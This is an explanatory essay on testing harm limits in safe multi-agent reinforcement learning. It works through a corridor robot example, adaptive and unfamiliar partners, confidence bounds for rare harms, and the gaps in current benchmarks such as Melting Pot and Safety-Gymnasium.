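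The result also depends on how the worker starts. If the worker starts by always taking the detour and never experiments, the tester will record zero harm and wrongly pass the 20% robot, so at least one run should start with a worker who always enters. *ApproxED* (2023) looks for approximate equilibria in games with continuous choices, and one of its methods uses groups of learned best responses. A group of workers with different starting habits would be useful here too.

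A harm-seeking partner can get stuck, as the chess opponent did, if collisions are so rare that it never causes one. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the network on games between the two agents. To test for harm, the tester could start with the partner that trained alongside the robot, or begin some episodes just before a likely collision.

The tester should then watch the harmful episodes, because a harm-seeking partner might exploit a fault in the simulator that has no equivalent in a real corridor. The Go exploit similarly depended on how computer programs score the final board, and human players would have judged AlphaZero the winner.

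### Letting both agents learn

The robot that goes 10% of the time passes while its policy is frozen, but it may stop passing if it learns again. If the company resumes training while the worker enters half the time, an ordinary harm limit allows the robot to go 20% of the time, and at that rate it behaves like the robot that failed. To keep passing, it needs a training method that holds x at 0.1, as the worst-case limit does.

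The speed of learning affects how much harm occurs before harm levels off. Suppose the worker again starts at y = 0.5 and the robot starts at x = 0.2. With the same weekly learning rule for the worker, harm peaks at about 0.11 if the company retrains the robot every week and about 0.15 if it retrains every four weeks. Harm settles at 0.1 in both cases, so the final average wouldn't show the difference.

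The order of updates can also determine whether the worker keeps the corridor, as in the earlier example starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. Both outcomes meet the harm limit, so the tester can tell them apart only by the worker's reward. The tester should try both simultaneous and alternating updates, with the robot learning faster in some runs and the worker in others.

An average over a long period can hide the worst harm during a run if the peak is short, and a short period may contain too few encounters for a reliable estimate. One solution is to save both policies at regular intervals and run each saved pair, with no further learning, for enough encounters to estimate the harm reliably.

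### Partners the robot has never met

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 tests for this problem. Agents first train together in one of 21 games. The tester then puts some of them into the same game with "background" agents they did not encounter in training. No agent learns during the test, and the main score is the average reward of the agents under test.

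Agents that did well with familiar partners did not always do well with unfamiliar ones. For each of three learning methods, Leibo and colleagues compared ordinary agents with versions trained to maximise the whole group's reward. With two of the methods, both versions did about equally well with their training partners in two coordination games, but the versions trained on group reward scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only how to cooperate, and less cooperative partners took advantage of them. A robot could have a similar weakness if everyone it trained with moved out of its way in time.

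#### Measuring the effect on the partners

A tester would adapt Melting Pot to measure harm by recording the harm cost to each background agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background agents' average reward as a possible sign of how the tested agents might affect people. They also measure how evenly that reward is spread. In their game of chicken, group-minded agents greatly raised the background agents' average reward but made it slightly less equal, probably because some background agents never found a cooperative partner.

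Harm can also be uneven, so the tester should compare the limit with the harm done to the worst-affected agent. If one of eight agents suffers harm of 0.4 and the others suffer none, the average is only 0.05.

Melting Pot also varies how many of the agents are strangers. A harm test could similarly place one robot among many people, or one person among many robots. A third kind of test gives every agent the same policy. If two copies of the 50% robot met in the corridor, they would collide a quarter of the time.

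If a corridor robot has a fixed x, a worker can never raise harm above x. But real robots react to what they see, so an unusual partner can lead them into situations that never came up in training. Leibo and colleagues created varied partners by rewarding background agents for particular behaviours and combining those behaviours with simple rules. One agent, for example, cleans a river only if others are cleaning it. A tester could similarly create a worker who stops halfway down the corridor, or one who enters only after the robot has yielded twice.

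None of this replaces retraining, because the background agents' policies are fixed. Melting Pot does include learners called exploiters, which train for up to a billion steps on a single test to estimate the best possible score, but they replace the agents under test, not the background agents. To test a harm limit, the tester would instead keep the robot fixed and train a new worker. The exploiters didn't always achieve the highest score, which is another reason not to treat a trained partner as the worst possible one.

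Training many partners takes a lot of computation. *SocialJax* (2025) implements this kind of social dilemma in software that runs on graphics processors, which should make repeated retraining more practical.

### How many episodes a rare harm requires

Some harms are serious enough that even a rate of one in a thousand is too high, and a short test may not contain any. If each of n independent episodes causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

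p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without harm to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Published tests often use far fewer episodes. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluated each policy over ten episodes at a time in a driving experiment. Ten episodes without a crash would still be consistent with a crash rate of up to 26% (the rule of three gives a slightly high estimate for so few episodes). *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which trains cooperating teams under shared constraints, uses 500 test episodes for each obstacle condition in its transport task. If one policy had no violations in those 500 episodes, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.6%. The six training runs produce 3,000 episodes per condition, but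 combining them would not justify a bound of 0.1% because they come from six different policies tested on the same 500 starting situations.

The bound also assumes that p stays the same, but p changes while the agents are learning. In the third step of the procedure, the independent unit is a whole learning run. If 20 runs stay within the limit throughout, up to about 14% of future runs could still break it, however many encounters each run contains.

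Testing is also difficult when harm is common but close to the limit. After the worker adapts, the 10% robot causes harm of exactly 0.1, so no amount of data can show that the harm is below 0.1. The company would have to leave a margin, for example by setting x to 0.09. Even then, it would need about 9,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that harm is below the limit.

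Searching through many partners biases the estimate in the other direction. The highest measured harm among 50 partners is probably too high, because the tester has partly selected for bad luck. The tester should run the worst partner again on new episodes and estimate its harm from those results alone.

### What current benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for safe multi-agent learning cover only the first step. Ji and colleagues' main multi-agent results in Safety-Gymnasium come from eight tasks in which several agents control parts of one simulated body, as in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The agents share a reward for moving forward and incur a cost for moving too fast. With a cost limit of 25, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit in seven tasks and MACPO in only four, based on ten evaluation iterations. These results help compare training methods, but the agents in these tasks don't have separate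 interests.

In another of Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a cost arises when a finger joint bends too far. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page also describes FreightFranka, which combines different kinds of robot in a setting based on automated warehouses. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered safety requirements for people working with AI systems.

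MultiGoal looks more like the corridor, because two agents move through the same space towards different targets. Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* documentation says the agents should avoid each other in the two harder levels, but it lists costs only for entering hazardous areas and, in the hardest level, for touching or moving vases. Judging by that list, two agents could collide repeatedly without any recorded harm. The easiest level has no costs, so every method in the Co2PO experiments had a perfect safety record there.

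Newer benchmarks improve other parts of the test:

- SafeDiSTL counts an episode as a safe success only if the team both reaches its goal and keeps the constraint. A team can't score well by standing still.
- *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) checks safety throughout training. It reports the share of agents that stay safe for an entire run, though this doesn't show whether the same agent is always the one in danger.
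- Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduce LaMaSafe, which tests whether agents can follow safety rules that people write in ordinary language. Their own method reduced violations but has no formal guarantee.
- *CRAX* (2026) provides faster simulations, some of them based on Safety-Gymnasium, but its tasks have a single acting agent.

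None of these benchmarks appears to retrain protected agents against a frozen constrained agent, and reviewers don't routinely look for this either. Kushwaha and colleagues classify test environments by whether they support several agents, how they define costs, what the tasks are and where the results might apply, but not by whether the protected agents adapt.

MultiGoal would be a practical place to add such a test. A researcher could give each agent its own harm cost for collisions between them, train them together, and then freeze one while the other keeps learning to reach its own targets. The researcher could then compare the learning agent's harm cost and the number of targets it reaches with those from a run in which it has the space to itself. This would show whether the agent had stayed safe only by keeping out of the way.
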